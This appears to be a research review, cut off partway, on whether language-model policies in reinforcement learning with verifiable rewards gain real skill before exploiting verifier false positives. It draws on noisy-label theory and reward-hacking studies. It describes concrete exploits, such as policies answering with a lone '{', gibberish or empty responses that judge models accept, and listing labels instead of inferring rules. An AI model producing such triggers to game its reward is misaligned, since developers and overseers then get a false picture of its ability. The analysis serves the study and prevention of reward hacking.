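# Do policies learn genuine skill before exploiting verifier false positives?

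## Verifier errors and what "skill first" would mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model responds to a maths problem or programming task, and a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. Responses that pass earn a reward, and training makes similar responses more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), training with rule-based checks and no prior fine-tuning on worked solutions raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

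The check only approximates what the developers want, though, and it is sometimes wrong. So a model can earn reward either by solving the task or by producing a wrong answer that passes. If models reliably learn the skill before they learn to exploit the check's errors, a developer could stop training in between and keep most of the skill. But people use "skill first" for several different claims, and a training curve that supports one of them may be no evidence for the others.

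### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because what training changes is a probability distribution: for each prompt, the policy gives every possible response some probability. The *verifier* is the program, or the second model, that accepts or rejects a response. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of training into four steps:

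1. The policy samples a group of G responses to the same prompt.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward, here 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. An update to the model's parameters raises the probability of responses that beat the average and lowers the probability of those that fell short.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It turns the comparison in step 3 into a number, the *advantage* of response i:

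$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of that response, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Every token of the response gets the same advantage, so an update reinforces the whole text, including parts that had nothing to do with passing. Each step of the *DeepSeek-R1* run used 16 responses to each of 32 questions.

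Suppose the verifier accepts one response out of eight. The accepted one has an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven others about −0.38 each. If it accepts six out of eight, an accepted response gets only +0.58. And if all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. A rare success therefore moves the policy a lot more than a common one, which will matter below for hard prompts. (Many implementations also penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Several of the experiments on verifier errors leave the penalty out.)

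Correctness affects the formula only through r_i, so when the verifier accepts a correct response and an incorrect one in the same group, both get the same training signal.

### How verifiers err

A *false negative* is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" when a string-matching checker expects "1/2". A *false positive* is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes all three tests in a suite but fails on a fourth input.

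Verifiers differ in the kinds of errors they tend to make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The survey also points out that what counts as "correct" is a choice, since someone who cares about valid reasoning will count a right answer reached through invalid steps as a false positive.

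Whether a policy learns skill before exploiting false positives depends most on whether it can influence the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if, given whether the response is right or wrong, the error is independent of the prompt and of everything else in the response. The standard example is flipping a random 10% of all rewards. Random errors mostly rescale the learning signal by the factor J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate), so learning slows but keeps its direction as long as J stays above zero.

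A *systematic* error depends on some property of the prompt and response, such as a keyword, a format, or an answer that is close but not equal to the right one. A *trigger* is a property of the response that makes the verifier wrongly accept it. A policy can't learn to produce random errors, but it can learn to produce a trigger. As it does, the verifier's error rate on the policy's responses rises even though the verifier hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

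Some verifier errors can be triggered on most tasks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a judge model accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer on 63% of 471 maths problems. Other errors are specific to one task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, where a given wrong program passes its task's weak tests every time the policy writes it. Such an error doesn't average out over training as random noise would, but it also offers no trick that works on other tasks. Some errors fall in between. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that should infer a rule from examples (say, that trains carrying red cars go east) but instead list the label of each train, which passes because the verifier checks only the labels.

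### Splitting the accepted responses

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the bookkeeping that makes the question precise. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response from the current policy. It has two parts:

$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p}$$

p_G is the probability of a correct response, and p_H the probability of an accepted error. The *hack share* q is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier has no false negatives, which makes p_G the *true reward*, the score a perfect verifier would give. The *verifier reward*, the one training actually maximises, is p. It depends only on the sum, so training is indifferent to how p divides between the two parts.

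The hack share differs from the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of *wrong* responses that the verifier accepts. If the policy is weak, the hack share can be large even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses at random. A policy that solves 5% of problems has p_G = 0.05 and p_H = 0.0475, so almost half of its rewards go to errors. Once the policy solves 90%, the hack share q is below 0.01. If the verifier's errors are purely random, the hack share can only fall as skill grows. If it rises on a fixed set of prompts while true reward is also rising, either the verifier's errors are systematic or the rise is an averaging effect (discussed below).

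Papers also differ in what they plot. Lyu and colleagues track accepted errors as a fraction of all responses, which corresponds to p_H, while others use the hack share q. The two can move in opposite directions. If (p_G, p_H) goes from (0.20, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.10), p_H doubles but q falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Both measures need a better check than the one used in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that such a check is usually unavailable for individual responses, so researchers mostly infer hacking from held-out tests and probes.

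### Three claims that go by the same name

With these quantities, "skill comes first" can mean any of the following:

- **Skill-first order.** True reward rises before the hack share does. There is an early stretch of training in which p_G grows while q stays flat or falls, and q takes off only afterwards.
- **Rise-and-fall curve.** True reward climbs, peaks and then declines, while verifier reward keeps going up.
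- **Per-prompt order.** On a given prompt, the policy finds the honest solution before it finds the exploit.

The rise-and-fall curve is the easiest to observe and probably the one most people have in mind when they say that a model "learned the task and then started cheating". It doesn't imply a skill-first order. Here is a made-up run:

| Point in training | p_G (true reward) | p_H | p (verifier reward) | q (hack share) |
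|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| End | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

True reward rises to a peak in the middle and then falls, while the hack share climbs throughout. In the first half, correct responses become two and a half times as common and accepted errors five times as common. Exploitation therefore spreads faster than skill from the start, but true reward still rises at first because there are plenty of rejected responses for both to replace.

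Moya and colleagues show exactly when the peak comes. Differentiating p_G = p(1 − q) with respect to training time gives

$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. The second is the correctness lost because a growing share of the accepted responses are wrong. True reward peaks when the loss overtakes the gain, then falls while verifier reward keeps rising. This peak can come long after q began to rise. In the first half of the table, the gain is about 0.37 and the loss about 0.07, so true reward rises by 0.30. In the second half, the gain is about 0.10 and the loss about 0.30, so true reward falls.

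The reverse can also happen. If a run goes from (0.20, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.35), the hack share first drops from 0.20 to 0.08 and then rises to 0.37. The order is skill first, and true reward never falls.

Deciding whether skill comes "before" exploitation also requires a threshold for when exploitation begins, since the policy may produce a few errors that the verifier accepts from the first step. Lyu and colleagues say an exploit begins at the first of two consecutive evaluations in which its rate is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value. A stricter or looser rule changes the measured onset and could change which appears to come first.

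### What averages over prompts conceal

Published curves nearly always average over many prompts, and the per-prompt order can't be read off them. Consider a training set that is half easy and half hard (again with invented numbers):

| Point in training | Easy: p_G, p_H | Hard: p_G, p_H | Overall true reward | Overall q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
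| End | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The policy did not go from solving to cheating on any prompt. It solved the easy prompts without ever exploiting them, and its exploits came on hard prompts it had never learned to solve. The two right-hand columns nevertheless look as if skill came first, because true reward rises by 20 points while the hack share stays flat, and only then does the hack share rise sharply. A developer who stopped at the middle point would avoid the exploit but would have gained nothing on the hard half.

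There is decent evidence that exploitation divides along these lines. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against four judge models in 12 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The starting model solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In 7 pairs the policy learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and in the other 5 it did so on neither set. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the advantage formula. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of responses on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

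The experiment is an imperfect model of an ordinary run. Lyu and colleagues planted the exploits during an earlier round of fine-tuning because the policy hardly ever produced them on its own, and the two pools came from partly different sources. They also trained separate policies on each pool, so the mixed run in the table is an extrapolation. Tests of finished models likewise link harder tasks to more exploitation, but they don't show when it emerges during training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports more shortcuts on more complex tasks, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hack rates rose with difficulty for most of the models and text games it covered.

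Averaging across prompts can make the overall hack share rise even when it rises on no individual prompt. The overall q is a weighted average of the per-prompt shares, with more weight on prompts where the verifier accepts more responses. Suppose q stays at 0.1 on one prompt and 0.6 on another throughout training, while acceptance rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on the first and from 0.10 to 0.90 on the second. The overall share rises from 0.16 to 0.34 only because the second prompt now supplies more of the accepted responses. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calculates that, for a small transformer doing single-digit multiplication, this effect would raise the overall share by 0.057 with every per-prompt share held fixed. That is small compared with a full takeover, but it matters when a paper's evidence for growing exploitation is a shift of a few percentage points.

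### Three views of the order

On the *skill-first view*, true reward generally rises while the hack share is still low, and exploitation spreads later, much as supervised networks tend to fit clean labels before noisy ones. On the *conditional view*, there is no general order, because the outcome depends on how easily the policy can reach the trigger and how hard the honest task is. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that an error's structure matters more than its rate. On the *inherited view*, the starting model already produces the wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and training mostly selects among them, so the hack share on a given prompt should stay near its value at step zero. Zhang's results on leaky code tests support this view.

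## Why supervised networks fit clean labels before noisy ones

The skill-first view draws on an older result about supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with fixed labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". When some of the labels are wrong, the network usually fits the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and used image classifiers far smaller than current language models. Researchers have a fairly good explanation for this pattern, but it depends on conditions that only some verifier errors meet.

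### Memorization comes late

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit completely random labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network has to memorize the examples more or less one at a time. That raised the question of whether networks memorize real data in the same way.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), replacing between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, then fell as the network fit the remaining labels. The network's decision boundaries also became more complicated at that stage, with many more held-out images so close to a boundary that a tiny change to the pixels would change their predicted class.

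A separate experiment trained a network for a single epoch (one pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points. The network classified some real images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When pure noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. So real examples share patterns, and a network learns some of them within one epoch.

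The rise and fall in held-out accuracy doesn't by itself show which labels the network fits first. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and tracked the mislabelled images separately. They sorted the network's predictions on these images into three groups: the true class, the wrong label it had been trained on, and anything else. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, even though it had only seen wrong labels for them. Later it switched to the wrong labels.

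This is much stronger evidence than the curve. The prediction on a single image changes from right to wrong, which is the supervised counterpart of the per-prompt order.

### How the majority cancels the flipped labels

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, explain the order through the gradients of individual examples. An example's gradient determines how training on that example would change the network's parameters. With two classes, it is

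$$\nabla \ell = (f - y)\,\nabla h$$

Here f is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the label (0 or 1), and h is the network's output before conversion into a probability. ∇h depends on the image but not on its label, so the label affects the gradient only through (f − y), which is negative when y = 1 and positive when y = 0. Flipping a label therefore reverses the direction of the gradient.

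Similar images have similar ∇h. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin prove this for very wide two-layer networks and confirm it numerically for deeper ones. So two similar images with opposite labels push the parameters in nearly opposite directions and largely cancel. If a fraction δ of the labels is flipped, the push that remains, relative to clean data, is

$$(1-\delta) - \delta = 1 - 2\delta$$

With 30% of labels flipped, that is 1 − 2(0.3) = 0.4. The network moves in the same direction as it would on clean data, at 40% of the speed. (The factor J for random verifier errors gives the same number when the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.3.)

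The cancellation doesn't last. Imagine 100 nearly identical images of one class, of which 70 have the right label and 30 the wrong one. Each example pushes in proportion to its remaining error:

| Predicted probability of the true class | Push from 70 correct labels | Push from 30 flipped labels | Net push | Flipped ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0.64 |
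| 0.7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the net push is 20, compared with 50 if all 100 labels were correct, and 20/50 is the 0.4 from the formula. As the prediction improves, the correctly labelled examples have less error left to correct and the flipped ones have more. The two sides balance when the prediction reaches 0.7. The network still classifies all 100 images correctly, but memorization now takes over, because the network can only reduce the loss further by using details that differ from image to image. Each flipped example pushes 2.3 times as hard on its own details as a correct one does, because its error is 0.7 rather than 0.3.

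Measurements on real networks follow this pattern. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained a network to tell 7s from 9s with 40% of labels flipped. The clean gradient began about 1.5 times as large as the noisy one, matching the 60:40 ratio of clean to flipped labels, and the two were about equal by the time test error reached its minimum. Until then, the network's error in reproducing the wrong labels rose steadily from 50% towards 100%.

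Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network, in which ∇h stays fixed throughout training. It doesn't strictly cover real networks, whose internal features change as they learn, but the ratio declined in the same way in an ordinary deep network on CIFAR-10. Fitting clean labels first doesn't seem to depend on depth, since Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved a version of the result for a linear classifier separating two clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples. If the clouds are tight enough, gradient descent first improves accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true labels. It eventually memorizes every wrong label, because the many dimensions provide the individual details that memorization needs.

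With more than two classes, the correct label doesn't even need a majority. Random flips spread over all the wrong classes, so the correct label only has to outnumber each of them separately. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin put the initial ratio of clean to noisy gradient for C classes at about

$$\frac{(C-1)(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

With ten classes and 40% of labels flipped evenly among the wrong classes, the correct label is 13.5 times as common as each wrong one, compared with 1.5 times for two classes. This helps explain why Arpit and colleagues still saw networks fit clean labels first after replacing 80% of the labels with random ones. A uniformly random label is right one time in ten, so about 28% of the labels were still correct, while each wrong class had about 8%.

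### Errors that pile up on one wrong answer

The argument holds only if the correct label is the most common one among similar examples. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that, because the errors may be concentrated in some groups of similar examples.

In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label error, stopped training early, and picked out the images where the network's prediction matched the given label. If the network had learned only from clean labels, nearly all of the labels on these images should be correct.

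| Label errors | Correct labels in the training set | Correct labels among those the stopped network agreed with | Correct labels the stopped network agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 80% | 98.8% | 88.5% |
| 50% random | 50% | 94.7% | 75.2% |
| 45% to one neighbouring class | 55% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| 20% depending on the image | 80% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 40% depending on the image | 60% | 90.8% | 82.2% |

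The third row has fewer wrong labels than the second, but the stopped network had learned far more of them. With 50% random errors, each wrong class gets under 6% of a class's labels. When 45% of the labels go to a single neighbouring class, the correct class keeps 55%, and the net push towards it is only a tenth of its strength with clean labels. Errors that depended on the image did little damage at the 20% level, so systematic errors do not necessarily stop a network from fitting clean labels first.

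Human mistakes look more like the third row than the second. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid people to relabel the CIFAR training images and found that they mostly confused classes that look alike. In the version with 100 classes, about 20% of the snakes and worms were given each other's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. A network trained on those three classes has no clean majority to follow, so it should learn the wrong label first if the cancellation argument holds. Wei and colleagues also report that networks memorize human errors differently from synthetic ones, and that methods for handling noisy labels do consistently worse on human errors.

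That fits a broader complaint that the synthetic label noise used in this literature may not represent realistic errors. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) confirmed the results of Arpit and colleagues on synthetic labels across many noise levels and architectures. But they point out that synthetic noise comes from an artificial distribution, and that small changes to it can lead to contradictory findings. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) likewise notes that methods that assume networks fit clean labels first often work better on random errors than on more realistic ones.

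### Errors with a visible mark

The other condition is that the wrong labels follow no simple pattern of their own. An invented example shows what happens when they do.

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. 100 of the dog pictures have a yellow square in the corner, and all 100 are mislabelled "cat". A linear classifier with three binary features (cat, dog, and yellow square) starts by giving every picture a 50% chance of being a cat.

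The 400 correctly labelled dogs push the dog feature towards the right answer with a total of 200, and the 100 mislabelled ones push it the other way with 50, which leaves a net push of 150 towards the right answer. The mislabelled dogs also push the yellow square towards "cat" with 50, and nothing opposes this because no correctly labelled picture has a square.

The classifier therefore starts learning the wrong rule at the first step, at a third of the speed of the right one. Early in gradient descent, it leans towards "dog" for the marked dogs, but by the time it is about 80% confident about the *unmarked* dogs, it classifies the marked ones as cats. A more conspicuous mark speeds this up. If the square's feature has a value above √3 (about 1.7) instead of 1, the classifier never gets the marked dogs right during training.

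If we remove the squares but leave the same 100 dogs mislabelled, the network can learn each wrong label only from the details of that dog's picture, and the push on those details is 0.5 instead of 50. The network has to learn each wrong label separately, which is why it learns random errors late.

Theory for deep linear networks supports the same conclusion. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. They would learn a strong correlation early even if it came from labelling errors.

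Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) ran the closest experimental test in *Late Stopping*. They counted a training example as *learned* at the first epoch when the network had predicted its given label for several epochs in a row. They then ranked 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 40% of them mislabeled, by how early the network learned them. When the label errors were random, 95.5% of the first 10,000 images learned had correct labels. When the errors depended on the image, 81.9% did.

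The share of correct labels hardly changed further down the ranking, going from 81.9% to 81.5% among the first 25,000 images learned. Roughly 4,600 of the 18,000 wrong labels therefore seem to have been learned alongside the clean ones. The measure counts whole epochs, so many images probably tie, which could explain some of this flatness. But the last 5,000 images were almost all mislabelled, so the usual order held for most of the wrong labels.

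Even random flips sometimes produce a wrong label that is easy to learn. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the mislabelled images their method failed to remove resembled typical members of the wrong class. The network learned these images earlier with the wrong labels than with the corrected ones, at an average position in the learning order of 22,341 before correction and 28,452 after.

None of these experiments planted a mark as clean as the yellow square, so the evidence for that case is indirect. The case matters because an exploitable false positive is much more like the marked dogs than like random flips. For instance, the lone "{" that a judge model accepted is a single feature that works across prompts. The analogy is limited mainly because a policy has to produce a response before it can be rewarded for it, whereas a classifier is trained on every wrong label from the first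 epoch.

### Early stopping and the hard examples it loses

If a network fits clean labels first, the obvious remedy is to stop training before it fits the noisy ones. The usual rule is to stop when accuracy on held-out examples no longer rises.

With random errors, this works even if the held-out labels are as noisy as the training labels. Suppose that 30% of binary labels are flipped and that the network's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then

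$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

When true accuracy improves from 80% to 90%, measured accuracy rises only from 62% to 66%, but the two curves still peak at the same point. This is not true for the marked dogs. If the held-out set has the same marks and the same wrong labels, a network that classifies every animal correctly scores 90%, while one that has also learned to use the yellow square scores 100%. Measured accuracy therefore keeps rising as true accuracy falls.

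Early stopping also leaves some correctly labeled examples unlearned when the errors are random. The last column of the table from Bai and colleagues shows that with 50% random errors, the stopped network agreed with only 75% of the *correct* labels. The other quarter were mostly examples it hadn't learned yet. Yuan and colleagues call these *clean hard examples*. They are images close to the boundary between two classes, or members of rare subtypes. A network learns them late, as it does wrong labels, because few other examples support them.

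A high loss can be a poor sign that an example is mislabelled, though it is commonly used as one. On CIFAR-100, Yuan and colleagues found that when the label errors depended on the image, only 43% of the 5,000 highest-loss images were mislabelled. This was hardly better than picking at random, since 40% of all the labels were wrong. Ranking images by when the network learned them worked much better, as 92% of the last 5,000 it learned were mislabelled.

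Their method, Late Stopping, uses this difference:

1. Train a network on the noisy data well past the point where early stopping would end the run.
2. Remove the examples that it hasn't learned by then.
3. Train a new network from scratch on what remains, and repeat until the expected share of wrong labels is gone.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% random label errors, this method kept 26,120 of the roughly 27,000 correctly labelled images, compared with 22,244 for an earlier method that is also designed to keep hard examples. Test accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary training. It took 9.5 hours of computing time, while a standard method for noisy labels took 3.3.

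Bai and colleagues tried a different way to lose fewer hard examples. They found that wrong labels damage the last layers of a network sooner than the first ones, so no single stopping point suits the whole network. Their *progressive early stopping* trains the full network for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, freezes the earlier layers, then restarts the later layers and trains them for only a few epochs each. With 50% random errors, test accuracy rose from 70.8% to 75.9%, and the share of correct labels that the network agreed with rose from 75% to 81%. Better timing helped less when 45% of labels were moved to a neighbouring class, because the network then learns right and wrong labels at nearly the same time. Accuracy rose by less than two points, and the network absorbed about as many wrong labels as before.

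In *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) make the related objection that a network fits some mislabelled data even early in training, so wrong labels affect any checkpoint to some degree. They write each parameter as a sum of two parts, let one change mainly early in training and the other mainly late, and discard the late-changing part when the network is used.

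Liu, Razavian and colleagues use *early-learning regularization* instead of early stopping. Their method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions on each image and adds a loss term that favours agreement with that average. For a mislabelled image, the early predictions mostly point to the true class, so the term counteracts the wrong label. For a correctly labelled image, the term keeps the gradient from vanishing once the network has learned the image. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.2%. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, it rose from 69.1% to 72.9%.

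This method depends on the early predictions being right. If a network had already learned something like the yellow square, the running average would contain the wrong answer too, and the extra term would reinforce that answer.

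## The case that genuine skill comes first

The best reason to expect skill to come first in reinforcement learning is that a policy, unlike a classifier trained on wrong labels, learns nothing from an exploit until it happens to write one.

Suppose a policy initially solves 40% of its problems and writes a particular exploit once in 100,000 responses. The verifier then accepts 40,000 correct responses for every exploit. If the run samples 8,000 responses per step, the exploit appears about once every 12 steps, and nearly all the responses that training reinforces are correct. True reward should therefore rise for some time even if the verifier is weak. It should fall only if the exploit later becomes common enough to replace correct responses.

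This argument assumes that the policy can improve honestly from its starting point and that it hardly ever produces the exploit at first. Some direct evidence suggests that policies have to find exploits by chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained policies on maths problems against a judge model with yes-or-no verdicts, using ten random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. If the exploit had been common from the start, the seed should have mattered less.

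Each of the five studies below reports how verifier reward and true reward changed in its own runs. Only some of the curves fit the view that genuine skill comes first, and none of the studies claims that this order holds in general.

### A fitted curve from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fitted a formula to the rise-and-fall curve that papers on verifiers still cite. Its policies learned to follow written instructions. No program can check whether a response follows instructions, so the reward came from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

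Having people score every checkpoint would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true reward, which the paper calls the *gold* reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the smaller models. They also scored the policy's responses with the gold model, but did not train the policy on those scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell.

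The formula gives the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is zero at the start by definition, and α and β are constants fitted to the runs. In these runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the training step count. This makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the curve has much the same shape over training time.

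To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Substituting this back gives a peak reward of βd\*. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. If training continues, the gold reward returns to its starting value at d ≈ 28. The peak's location is very sensitive to the ratio of the constants. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 moves it down to a KL divergence of 20.

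Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from training, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same as the smaller policy's. The study compared only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

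The formula can't be used as evidence that true reward rises first, because it produces an initial rise for *any* α and any positive β. As d approaches zero, −β log d grows without limit, which makes the slope positive. Even α = −1 gives a tiny initial rise. The paper notes that the formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The measured scores did rise early on, so the rise is real, but the fit is least reliable in the first steps of training, where an early exploit would show up.

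The small reward model's score and the gold reward also diverge before the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues compared training with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Early on, the trained policy needed a larger gain in the small reward model's score than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same gold reward.

A gap like this can arise without exploitation. Suppose the small model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise with the same variance as the gold reward. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in gold reward. Selecting for high scores therefore opens a gap immediately, although the gold reward keeps rising at half the rate of the score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold reward can never fall as the small model's score rises.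 The later fall in gold reward therefore suggests something besides independent noise, such as errors that the policy can learn to produce.

This is good evidence for a rise-and-fall curve, in a setting that predates RLVR. It provides little evidence about whether skill comes before exploitation, because both scores are continuous and there is no share of hacks to track.

### Late takeovers in mathematics and logic

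Among runs with real verifiers, the closest match to the skill-first view comes from mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with GRPO. A rule-based checker compared each answer with the key, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job judged only the answers the checker rejected. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, score the policy's responses.

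For about 450 steps, the training reward stayed close to the score GPT-4o gave the policy's responses. Then the training reward surged, and towards the end of the run GPT-4o's score dropped steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish. Each step used eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, so the policy had written about 3.7 million responses before the exploit became visible.

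The same judge was also hacked on two other training sets:

| Training problems | Step at which the rewards separate | Benchmark score before training | After training, rule-based checker only | After training, fine-tuned judge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (maths) | about 450 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | about 400 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | about 200 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

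The scores in the first two rows are averages over six maths benchmarks, at the best checkpoint of each run. Both runs gained about 14 points before exploitation ruined them, and this rise and fall fits a skill-first order. The third row fits less well, because the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was no higher than before training. The policy may still have improved on the training questions.

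A comparison between two judges supports the idea that policies have to find exploits. The judge model accepted meaningless symbols as correct answers in 23.6% of tests before fine-tuning and 29.5% afterwards. Both versions had this weakness, but the policy trained against the original never exploited it and reached 57.3 on the maths benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. With only two runs to compare, the difference could also be due to chance.

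The agreement over the first 450 steps doesn't rule out early exploitation. The difference between the two rewards is the rate of accepted errors minus the rate of wrongly rejected correct answers, so a small rise in both could cancel out. An exploit in one response out of a hundred could also easily go unnoticed, because with one response to each of 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

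GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of exploits either. It agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary answers, but Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which single symbols and generic opening phrases got it to accept 14.6% of wrong responses on average. This weakness would mostly affect the later part of the run, where GPT-4o's score may have overstated how much the policy could still solve. The early agreement is decent evidence that exploitation was rare on average while accuracy rose, but it doesn't establish whether skill came before exploitation on individual prompts.

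*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* avoids the cancellation problem. The researchers wanted to find out what makes models list train labels instead of inferring a rule, so they trained two copies of the same base model with the same recipe but different verifiers. One verifier checked only whether the output gave the right labels. The other renamed every train and car before checking the labels, so that "train0" might become "t1", which meant that a general rule would still pass but a list of named trains would fail.

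Both checks can run on the same response, and a response that passes the first but fails the second is a shortcut. The gap between the two rewards therefore measures the errors that the first check accepts. With the weaker verifier, this gap opened midway through training and kept widening, but it stayed near zero throughout with the stricter one, so the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts.

Gupta and Joshi report that the gap opened at about step 250 and was 3.5 points on a 10-point scale at step 500. They classify the run as a plateau, in which true reward stalled while verifier reward rose. If true reward was rising before it stalled, the run supports the view that skill comes first, even though true reward did not later fall. It resembles the invented run that went from (0.60, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.35), where accepted errors replaced rejected responses and the share of correct responses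 stayed the same. This is a single training comparison on one logic benchmark, and the gap is again an average over tasks of very different difficulty.

### Improvement and exploitation at the same time

This view fits the evidence less well when the verifier grades open-ended answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and others a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). For evaluation, a panel of three more capable models from different companies applied the same rubrics.

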